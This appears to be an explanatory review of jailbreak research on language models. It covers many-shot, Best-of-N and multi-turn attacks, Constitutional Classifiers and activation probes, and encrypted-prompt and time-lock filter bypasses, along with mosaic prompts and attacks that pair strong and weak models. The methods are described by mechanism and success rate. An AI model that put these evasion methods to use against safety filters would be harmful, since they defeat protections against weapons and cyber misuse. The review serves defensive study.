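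Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter curve to the invented labels, but prompt length could also be a reason. Their training prompts contained up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults, so the test prompts were never longer than those used in training. Anil and colleagues, by contrast, trained on at most ten examples and tested on up to 30. The small model also had trouble reading the invented labels, which probably made sanitising look more effective than it would be on a stronger model.

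The early conclusion therefore needs narrowing, because training can change the exponent, at least for a small model and a few dozen examples. It is less clear whether training can do so over hundreds of examples. On one set of questions, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that their fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That was four times the input limit for Llama 3.1 8B in their set-up, but it is a small part of the context window of many current models.

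### Trying again

Best-of-N jailbreaking sends random variations of one request, such as versions with altered capitalisation, until one of them gets a harmful answer. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each try has a probability *p* of 0.1% of succeeding, a thousand tries give a 63% chance of at least one success. A training fix that cuts *p* to 0.01% raises the number of tries needed for the same chance to 10,000. This proportional increase is a better result for the developer than the many-shot curve shows, but tries are cheap. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) spent $9 on 100 tries per request against GPT-4o and succeeded on half of their 159 harmful requests.

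With 10,000 tries, the success rate was 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single plain request had worked on Claude 0.6% of the time. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama model trained with circuit breakers, the training method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, compared with 94% for a similar model without it. The researchers checked the successes by hand, though they counted incomplete answers as successes if the information was relevant.

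The measured success rate rose much more slowly than the simple formula predicts. On Claude it was 41% after 100 tries. If every request had the same chance per try, success after 10,000 tries would have been practically certain. Hughes and colleagues instead fitted a power law,

$$-\log(\text{attack success rate})=a\,N^{-b},$$

and used the first 1,000 tries to forecast the result after 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

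Much of the difference comes from averaging over easy and hard requests. Suppose jailbreak attempts succeed 1% of the time for half the requests in a test set and 0.001% of the time for the other half. After a thousand tries per request, the attacker will have succeeded on nearly all of the first half and almost none of the second, or about 50% overall. Someone who applied the average rate to every request would predict 99%. In the experiment, requests that took many tries on one model usually took many on the others, which suggests that some requests are harder for any model.

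*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows that such averaging can produce an apparent power law, which breaks down once only the hardest request in the set remains. The chance of failure then falls exponentially. A forecast for a particular test set can therefore be wrong if it extends far beyond the number of attempts researchers made.

The tries may also not be independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a Best-of-N result is meaningful only if the tries differ, which requires randomness in the prompt, the model or the defence. Repeatedly sending the same prompt to a system that always gives the same answer amounts to one try. Hughes and colleagues got at least 3.5 times as many successes from 500 varied prompts as from 500 repeats of the same prompt on the three models they compared. A prompt that had worked succeeded again only about 30% of the time.

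*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) raises a smaller statistical problem. Hughes and colleagues stopped sampling each request after its first success, so their data do not contain a fixed number of independent tries per request. Correcting for this did not change the 2025 paper's theorems or main figures.

Repeated attempts also make other jailbreaks more effective. A many-shot prompt with 100 examples of bad behaviour alone worked on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Best-of-N alone needed about 6,000 tries to reach a 74% success rate, but only 274 when combined with the many-shot prompt. A developer who tested the many-shot prompt only by itself might have considered that jailbreak nearly fixed.

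### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that training of this kind can never be enough. Their theorem needs stronger assumptions than its common summary suggests, which is that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour to which a model gives a non-zero probability.

They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and describe the model's text as a mixture of a badly behaved source and a well-behaved one:

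$$P=w\,P_{-}+(1-w)\,P_{+}.$$

Here *w* is the weight of the bad source before the model has read anything. Training makes *w* small but leaves it above zero. The theorem also assumes that the bad source stays bad after any prompt, with an average score of at most some negative number γ. Finally, the two sources must remain distinguishable, meaning that for each new sentence from the bad source, the log of the ratio between its probability under the bad source and under the good one must average more than a fixed amount *d*.

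Under these assumptions, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right).$$

In the proof, the prompt consists of sentences that the bad source would write. Each sentence multiplies the odds of that source by about *e*^*d*, so the odds grow exponentially with the number of sentences, while training has reduced them only once. Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments on Llama models that ln(1/*w*) is 18 to 30 and *d* is 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of one to seven sentences. If *d* is 5, making the bad source a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt by less than a sentence and a half.

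They also conjecture that RLHF makes part of the problem worse. Their estimate of *d* was about five times as high for a model with RLHF as for one without it, so training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

The theorem is sound, but it is much harder to apply to a real model than the short version suggests. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so the "non-zero" condition rules out very little. The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that a bad source stays bad whatever comes before it. If a model learned to return to refusing after any amount of harmful text, it would contain no such source and the theorem wouldn't apply. Recovery training and the fine-tuning by Ackerman and Panickssery both aim to teach this. The theorem shows that making bad behaviour rarer is not enough if the bad source survives, but it doesn't show that these methods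 must fail.

Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so in their experiments Wolf and colleagues substituted a model fine-tuned to behave badly. They tested attitudes, such as disagreeableness, and scored only the next sentence. A correct technical answer several pages long is harder to get, and the experiments didn't test for one. The theorem also covers only the model, whereas the system around it can reject a prompt or withhold an answer.

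### Conversations that escalate

Wolf and colleagues proved a related result for conversations. The model's refusals become part of the text and strengthen the good source, so an attacker needs more text in a conversation than in a single prompt. In practice, though, attackers often do better in conversations because they can read each reply and change their approach.

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) compared single-prompt attacks with attacks through conversation on eight open-weight models. The researchers sent each model 1,024 separate prompts and also had an attacking model converse with it. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products.

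| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average rose from 13.1% to 64.2%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, although their figures range from about 1.7-fold to 8.5-fold. They tried five strategies, including gradual escalation, role-play and rewording a refused request. For most models, the choice of strategy mattered much less than which model they attacked. They link the small increase for Gemma to Google's emphasis on safety, but Gemma was also by far the smallest model tested and may have been worse at following a long manipulation. They used a language model to judge the answers, and they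 warn of false positives and negatives.

Some of the increase in these results may come from having more chances, although they are often taken as evidence that a long conversation wears down a model's safeguards. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% for single attempts and 86% over five turns, and attributes the gain partly to erosion of the model's defences. Five independent attempts at 35% each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Requests differ in difficulty, so real repeats would probably do somewhat worse, and adapting between turns may explain some of the gain. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out more generally that a higher multi-turn success rate can reflect better prompts, better decisions about when to change direction, or a larger search budget.

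Measured success rates also depend on the judge. With ten attempts, *MultiBreak* (2026) reports success rates above 88% on every model it tested according to one judge, and above 78% according to another. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran only five conversations per model. Both jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.6 and the only one of Gemini 3.1 Pro came in the first round, and only one jailbreak in the whole test clearly depended on the attacker adapting after a refusal.

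Newer commercial models vary even more. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 of them without their usual filters. Attack success rates rose from 2.2% on single prompts to 11.2% in conversations for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three of Amazon's Nova models had lower rates in conversations, with Nova Lite's falling by 35 percentage points. These rates are per attack, and conversations averaged nearly five attacks, so the chance of at least one success in a conversation may be higher.

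Under the same test, some models resisted most conversational attacks, while others failed against most of them. This is encouraging for training because it shows that a high failure rate isn't inevitable when users can reply. Switching on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its rate by 45 points. But Claude's rate rose fivefold from single prompts to conversations, so a low rate on single prompts doesn't guarantee a low rate in conversations.

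### Limits on length, attempts and accounts

The success of a many-shot attack depends on the number of examples, so a provider can stop it by limiting how many fit in the prompt. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) calls a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but the company didn't want to take long inputs away from everyone. A tight limit could work for a bookseller's assistant that only answers short questions, but not for a tool that edits whole novels. Length limits also do little against attacks that need only a few sentences, and estimates by Wolf and colleagues suggest that such attacks exist.

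The interface can make the attack harder without shortening the context window. When Anil and colleagues did their work, the ChatGPT and Claude chat products already did not let users insert invented assistant messages, so the standard attack needed the programming interface. Attackers can get around this by relabelling the speakers, which in the paper's tests changed the height of the curve but not its slope.

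Classifying prompts avoids some of the drawbacks of a general limit, because the system can single out prompts that look like a long run of harmful exchanges. The defence that reached 2% is one of the methods that Anthropic describes as classifying and modifying the prompt before the model receives it. A classifier that reads the whole conversation, including the answer, can also catch escalation when the last message looks innocent.

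Rate limits slow down repeated attempts. If a provider allows an account 100 suspicious requests a day, 10,000 tries take more than three months. The limit counts only suspicious requests because an honest customer may easily send 100 ordinary ones a day. Even so, 100 tries per request were enough for Hughes and colleagues to succeed on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a daily limit of that size would only slow down a patient attacker.

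Suspending accounts makes a bigger difference, because the attacker can then lose her account after a failed attempt. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 0.1%, and the provider detects 5% of the failures and closes the account at the first detection. The attacker then has only about a 2% chance of succeeding before losing the account, however many tries she planned. If a training fix cuts the success rate per try tenfold, the chance falls to about 0.2%. A partial training fix therefore remains useful under these conditions, because the attacker can't offset the lower success rate by planning more tries.

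She can make up for it by opening more accounts. With a 2% chance on each, about 50 accounts would restore her 63% chance, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new ones and whether the provider can link them. Closing accounts at the first alarm would also shut out honest users. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message, 63% of them would lose their accounts within a thousand messages. Waiting for three detections would protect most of them, but it would raise the attacker's chance per account from 2% to about 6%. These limits, like the ban on prefills, don't protect a downloaded model.

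## Classifiers that read prompts and answers

A classifier screens messages by their meaning, unlike a perplexity filter or limits on length and attempts. The bookseller could train a second model solely to recognise spoilers, then use it to check each question and each reply.

The best-documented filter of this kind is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in early 2025 and redesigned within a year. Both versions guard mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

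### Turning written rules into a filter

Anthropic built the first version as follows:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that defines allowed and forbidden content. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas.
2. Have Claude write many prompts and answers for every category, harmless as well as harmful.
3. Vary these examples by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
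4. Train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, adding harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false alarms.
5. Place the two classifiers around the model. The output classifier scores the answer while the model is writing it, and can stop it partway through.

Because the rules are ordinary text, Anthropic can respond to a new attack by editing them and generating new examples. The rewriting in step 3 also prepares the classifiers for some of the unfamiliar forms that get past refusal training. But as with refusal training, protection against a disguise missing from the examples depends on how well the training generalises.

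The classifiers cut attack success from 86% to 4.4%, but they also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The rise in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. If the true increase were also 0.38 points, a service with ten million conversations a day would refuse 38,000 more of them.

The 183 testers who spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak were testing an earlier prototype, which refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to be practical. Anthropic had reduced both problems by the time of its public challenge in February 2025. No participant got answers to all eight questions in the first five days of the challenge, but four did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Another jailbreak was borderline because the participant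 had to supply parts of one answer.

Participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats. The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal could learn this only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated suspicious users and retrained them. But participants had a seven-day deadline, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

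### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Further testing showed that attackers could split a request into innocent-looking fragments, or get the model to answer in code words and riddles. Suppose a customer tells the bookseller's assistant to call each suspect by the name of a flower, and the assistant replies, "It was the tulip." An output classifier that receives only this sentence can't identify it as a spoiler. More training wouldn't help, because the information the classifier needs is in the prompt.

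Such disguises make the model's answers worse. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The researchers were worried by the difference between the two attacks, since it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks each new part of the answer together with everything before it. The company's existing input classifier could do this without special training. This needed 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers, so Anthropic developed two designs that needed less. It paid attackers to test all four.

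| System | Computing cost compared with the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Here, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would. A grading model measures detail by checking each answer against Anthropic's list of topics that a full answer should cover.

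The evidence is thin for Anthropic's conclusion that the exchange classifier more than halved the rate of successful attacks. It had two vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the old pair's rate, and that difference could easily be luck. The three newer designs together had eight in about 993,000 attempts, compared with almost 19 expected at the old rate, which is less likely to be luck. Even this comparison is rough, because the guarded models, the rewards and some of the questions changed between rounds.

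### A cheap screen before an expensive check

In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. If the screen costs *c*₁, the full check costs *c*₂ and the screen passes on a fraction *f* of traffic, the average cost is

$$C=c_1+f\,c_2.$$

Suppose the screen uses 2% as much computing as the main model, the full check uses 50%, and the screen sends 5% of traffic to the full check. Together they use 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.5%, whereas running the full check on everything would use 50%.

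Developers set a low threshold for the screen to flag an exchange and accept many false alarms, because each one only triggers a second check. A miss is more serious because the exchange never reaches the better classifier. If the screen catches 98% of attacks and the full check catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%.

Anthropic's first cascade used a screen that needed about a third as much compute as the full check and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute per request, measured in full checks, was therefore 0.33 for the screen and 0.10 for the second stage, so the screen accounted for 77% of the total. Making the second classifier more efficient could save little more, so the next improvement had to come from a screen that used less compute.

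No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got answers to every question past this cascade at the required level of detail. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme can therefore fail to find a universal jailbreak even when one exists.

### Probes on the model's activations

The cheaper screen was a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses activations the main model has already computed. At each token *t*, it takes a weighted sum of the activations *a* and turns it into a probability of harm:

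$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot a_t+b).$$

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Anthropic estimates that a probe on every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about eight billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to give useful scores in the middle of an answer is harder. Suppose two answers from the bookseller's assistant both begin "The detective gathered everyone in the library", but only one names the murderer. The training data labels that whole answer harmful and the other harmless. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% score throughout the shared opening, even though the opening doesn't reveal the murderer.

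Anthropic instead averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, to give a smoothed score *z*, and weights the loss at each token by that score:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \omega_t\,\ell(y,\sigma(z_t)),\qquad \omega_t=\frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/\tau}}.$$

*y* is the label for the whole exchange, ℓ is the ordinary loss for one token, and τ controls how strongly the high-scoring tokens dominate. A low-scoring opening has little weight, so the probe can rate it harmless even if harm comes later. A confident alarm in a harmless answer has a large weight, which makes the penalty large. The averaging prevents one odd token from triggering an alarm.

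On about 7,000 exchanges recorded from human attackers, the probe was almost as accurate as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The two classifiers tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic, and for suspicious exchanges the system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the separate classifier.

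Anthropic tried this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. The system needed about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the old pair. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computing Claude Opus 4 needs. Testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

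The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Anthropic reran it, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The clearest gain from the redesign is therefore that it uses less compute.

Even a filter that blocks only 0.05% of exchanges will mostly block innocent people if attacks are rare. Suppose ten exchanges in a million are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The filter blocks 500 in a million, so at least 490 of those are false alarms. That may be acceptable if a false alarm only means one refused answer, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts automatically.

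Google also uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that existing designs that worked on short inputs often failed on long ones. New designs fixed this, but the probes also needed more varied training data to generalise more widely. Like Anthropic, Google got the best accuracy with little compute by pairing probes with a language model that reads the text.

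The newest results come from the developer Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. Because they labelled each request, action and explanation separately, the score can rise at a harmful request and fall when the model refuses, which lets the refusal reach the user.

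This probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text detected 72.7%. Earlier probes were usually less accurate than such monitors. The researchers set the probe to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless conversations, a rate that would be far too high on everyday traffic. In one test, running the probe on an extra processor reduced output speed by only 0.6%.

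When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on their model, the probe lowered the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. These attackers had adapted to the model but not to the probe. The researchers also counted an attack as blocked if the alarm came before the end of the answer, even though a user might already have read something harmful by then.

Activations may be harder to manipulate than a model's final answer, as Anthropic argues, but *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers disguised activations and got past monitors that read them.

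### Known jailbreaks against ordinary filters

Many published jailbreak success rates come from tests on models without filters, so they can overstate how vulnerable a finished product is. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten known jailbreak methods against six filters, which checked the prompts and, where possible, the answers. They used 417 harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and 417 harmless ones on matching topics, such as the history of bomb technology.

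They found that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak. Before adding any jailbreaks, they had also measured how well the filters separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
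| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard flagged everything, so its success against jailbreaks isn't evidence that it can recognize them. The main finding holds without PromptGuard, because o3 missed at most 9% of the attempts for any combination of jailbreak and model. But o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per sample. LlamaGuard took only 0.03 seconds but missed many more attempts, including 48% for one combination.

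These jailbreaks were designed to defeat the model, not the filter. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues let an automated attacker keep searching until its result also passed OpenAI's moderation service. This raised its success rate from 28.4% to 88.3%, close to the 97.6% it achieved with no filter. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort an attack requires, but in this experiment the average number of search rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4.

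Anthropic's filters held up much better against people trying to defeat them. One likely reason is that they cover a narrow subject and were trained on examples written in the style of jailbreaks, whereas a general moderation service has to judge everything from harassment to fraud. Adding more layers does not guarantee protection either. McKenzie and colleagues defeated the layers of an open-source system one at a time, with a 71% success rate.

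### Retraining the filter after each new attack

If attackers will eventually get past any fixed defence, a developer can try to respond to each weakness faster than they can exploit it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Rapid Response* after strong defences failed soon after publication, including the circuit-breaker method, which attackers broke within hours of its release.

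They gave their system one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model identified how each example worked and wrote 1,000 similar attempts aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then trained an input classifier on these attempts and ordinary user questions, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

Averaged over three models, this cut the success rate of the same strategies more than 240-fold, and that of variants, such as a different cipher or a longer list of examples, more than 15-fold. Adding the generated attempts lowered the average success rate across both groups from 12% to about 1.3%. Rules that match patterns of characters also worked well against the original strategies, but lost much more of their effect against the variants.

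Retraining a filter is faster than retraining the model. The classifier in this experiment had only eight billion parameters, and because it gave one kind of judgement, the developer mainly had to check how many attacks it missed and how many honest questions it blocked. A change to the main model needs much wider testing because it can affect any answer, even in mathematics or programming. The developer can also replace a faulty filter without withdrawing the model.

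Rapid response protects people only if the developer notices the attack in time. Peng and colleagues assumed that a review could identify harmful answers after they reached users. They also point out that the approach suits misuse requiring sustained access to a jailbroken model. A fix that arrives after two weeks can interrupt a cyberattack planned over a month, but it is too late if the first answer contained everything the attacker needed. Attackers who know how the system learns may also design jailbreaks that are hard to learn from.

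### When the model can read more than the filter

Some filters lack the safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues called for. For example, one jailbreak from Xin and colleagues hides the request in encoded form inside program code. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 1% to 10% of these prompts, depending on the target model, while o3 flagged at least 97%.

In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) exploited the same gap in commercial products. They encoded requests so that reading them took more computation than a small input filter could perform. They succeeded with all 12 of their test requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek and Grok 3, and with 11 of the 12 on Mistral's chat service.

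ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted. They often began to produce harmful text and then removed it, which suggests that an output filter caught it. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on preventing harmful outputs. Twelve requests are a small sample, and the companies have since released newer models, but the reasoning still holds because the attacker can disguise the question in any way the model can decode, while the answer has to be useful to a person.

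They also found that updating a filter can weaken it. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard gave encoded prompts a score of almost 1, meaning a near-certain attack, while the second gave them 0.10 or less. The two versions performed similarly on standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the loss.

In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* reported that researchers at the security company Adversa AI had got past the filters with encrypted prompts. The filters could not read these prompts, but the chat systems could decrypt them with their own code-running tools. A more intelligent filter could not have closed this gap. The researchers had told xAI, the maker of Grok, in June and had received no reply. The attack had become less successful against Gemini by August, but they did not know whether Google had changed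 a filter or the model.

A filter cannot read properly encrypted text without decrypting it, however intelligent it is. If the model uses a tool to decrypt the text, the system can check the text again when the tool returns it, and check any answer before the tool encrypts it. This is partly system design, because the developer has to decide where the filter runs. A probe might also help, since it uses the model's activations after the model has read the decrypted request.

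### A proof that some prompts can't be filtered

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no fast prompt filter is good enough for some models. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

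The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time to solve but that its creator can finish quickly. The standard example is

$$f(n,r)=r^{2^t}\bmod n,\qquad n=pq,$$

where *p* and *q* are secret prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. As far as anyone knows, a person without the primes has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in succession, and using more computers at once doesn't help. The creator knows the primes and can first replace the enormous exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

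With *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the exponent is 1,024. Dividing it by 20 leaves a remainder of 4, so the creator computes 2⁴ = 16. Someone who doesn't know the primes must square ten times to get the same answer. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long and a much larger *t*.

In the proof, the solution to the puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request. The attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. Such a prompt can be worded in enough ways for the choice of words to carry a message. The model has time to recover the message, solve the puzzle and obey the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

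The cryptographic assumption that such puzzles exist is common. The assumption about the model is harder to accept, because the proof constructs a model that examines the wording of its prompts for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived. The theorem therefore shows that no fast prompt filter works for every possible model, but it does not show that filters must fail for Claude or Gemini.

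Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, such as the flaw that attackers used in 2016 to steal over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Fairoze and colleagues, inspired by the theorem, defeated several commercial filters with only simple ciphers. Unlike the prompts in the theorem, theirs contained an open request to decode something, so a filter could have treated them as suspicious, though it would also have blocked people who are learning about codes.

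Two extensions cover stronger filters. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, no efficient filter can detect the harmful prompts, even one that runs longer than the model. That would require a sabotaged model, which is a different problem from an ordinary jailbreak. Ball and colleagues also show that a filter that paraphrases each prompt to destroy any hidden message fails if the message is hidden with a watermarking method that survives the kinds of edits the filter makes.

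These results about prompts don't rule out an output filter that recognises the harmful answer. Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit on output filters, which holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. But the proof assumes that harm is itself hard to recognise. In it, a harmless-looking answer counts as harmful because of a puzzle hidden in its wording, which the filter can't solve in time. They say that where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build.

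A filter therefore has a much better chance of stopping weapon recipes than subtler harms. A chemist can recognise instructions for a nerve agent, so a well-trained classifier can in principle do the same. Ball and colleagues' example of a difficult case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer, where the harm may become clear only after someone has carried out the plan. Their theorems concern filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't rule out probes.

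## Harmful work split into innocent-looking requests

A customer can find out the murderer's name without asking for it. If the novel has twelve suspects, she can ask whether the gardener has an alibi, whether the doctor is alive at the end, and which characters return in the sequel, and keep ruling out suspects until one is left. A reader who had put the book down for a month might ask any of these questions, and a helpful assistant should answer them.

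No single answer is wrong, so refusal training has nothing to correct. A filter that checks one message or exchange at a time has the same problem, because the harm comes from the combination of requests or from the person making them, and the filter has no access to either.

### Limits in principle

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that filters which judge meaning have limits that better machine learning can't remove. They start from Rice's theorem, a result in computing that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Being malware is such a property, so no filter can be right about every piece of code a model might write. They concede that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. It also rules out only perfect filters, and imperfect antivirus software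 is still useful.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a filter that checks only the answer can never be certain that an innocent-looking sentence is innocent, because some code can always turn forbidden answers into permitted ones. A filter that blocked everything that might be a coded secret would have to block everything. But a real filter can go by what is likely, and one that also reads the prompt can detect the instruction to use a code. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover filters that check the prompt and answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

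Their argument about split tasks is harder to answer. They describe a forbidden result *w* as

$$w=S(e_1,e_2,\ldots,e_n),$$

where each *e* is a permitted piece and *S* is the structure that joins the pieces. Their main example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can be ordinary programming, and a user can request them in separate conversations. A filter that reads one conversation doesn't have the other pieces or the structure. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. They note that Isaac Asimov had found a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics: several robots could each do something apparently innocent and together poison a human being.

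The method is limited because the attacker has to know how the pieces fit together. A model could supply every letter in a weapon recipe by listing the alphabet, but only someone who already has the recipe could put the letters in order. The dangerous pieces are those large enough to save the attacker real work but small enough to look ordinary. How many of these exist depends on the task, and Glukhov and colleagues say the risk needs assessing case by case.

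The same group later worked on measuring how much forbidden information a set of answers leaks. The bookshop gives a simple version of the idea. If all the suspects are equally likely at the start, the leak in bits is

$$\log_2\frac{\text{suspects before}}{\text{suspects after}}.$$

Narrowing twelve suspects to one takes about 3.6 bits of information. An answer that halves the list leaks one bit, so four well-chosen questions are enough even if the assistant only answers yes or no. The bookseller could cap the total information leaked to each customer, but a strict cap would also stop an honest reader after a question or two about the gardener.

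Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, where access controls and user monitoring are standard ways to manage risks that nobody can eliminate.

### A strong model paired with a weak one

An attacker can also divide the work between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired strong models that refuse harmful requests with weaker ones that mostly comply. In one experiment, the goal was to produce working code with a deliberate security hole, which an attacker might slip into an open-source project. The strong model wrote sound code for an ordinary task, and the weaker model added the flaw. The table shows how often this succeeded on 300 test cases, as judged by GPT-4.

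| Weak model | Alone | Alone, task split | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% |

Opus alone never succeeded because it nearly always refused. Splitting the task and giving both halves to the same weak model helped little or made results worse, so most of the gain came from the strong model's skill.

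Some tasks have no obvious harmless part. For these, the weak model generated related but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. On 130 hacking tasks, this raised Mixtral's success rate from 10.8% to 21.5%.

Jones and colleagues expect the problem to grow as both the weak and the strong models improve. Their figures support this better for the weak model. With Llama 2 70B as the weak model, replacing Haiku with the much more capable Opus raised the success rate by less than four percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Replacing the 13B version of Llama with the 70B version raised the success rate with Opus from 4% to 43%. A company's unchanged model may therefore become more useful to attackers when someone else releases a better open model.

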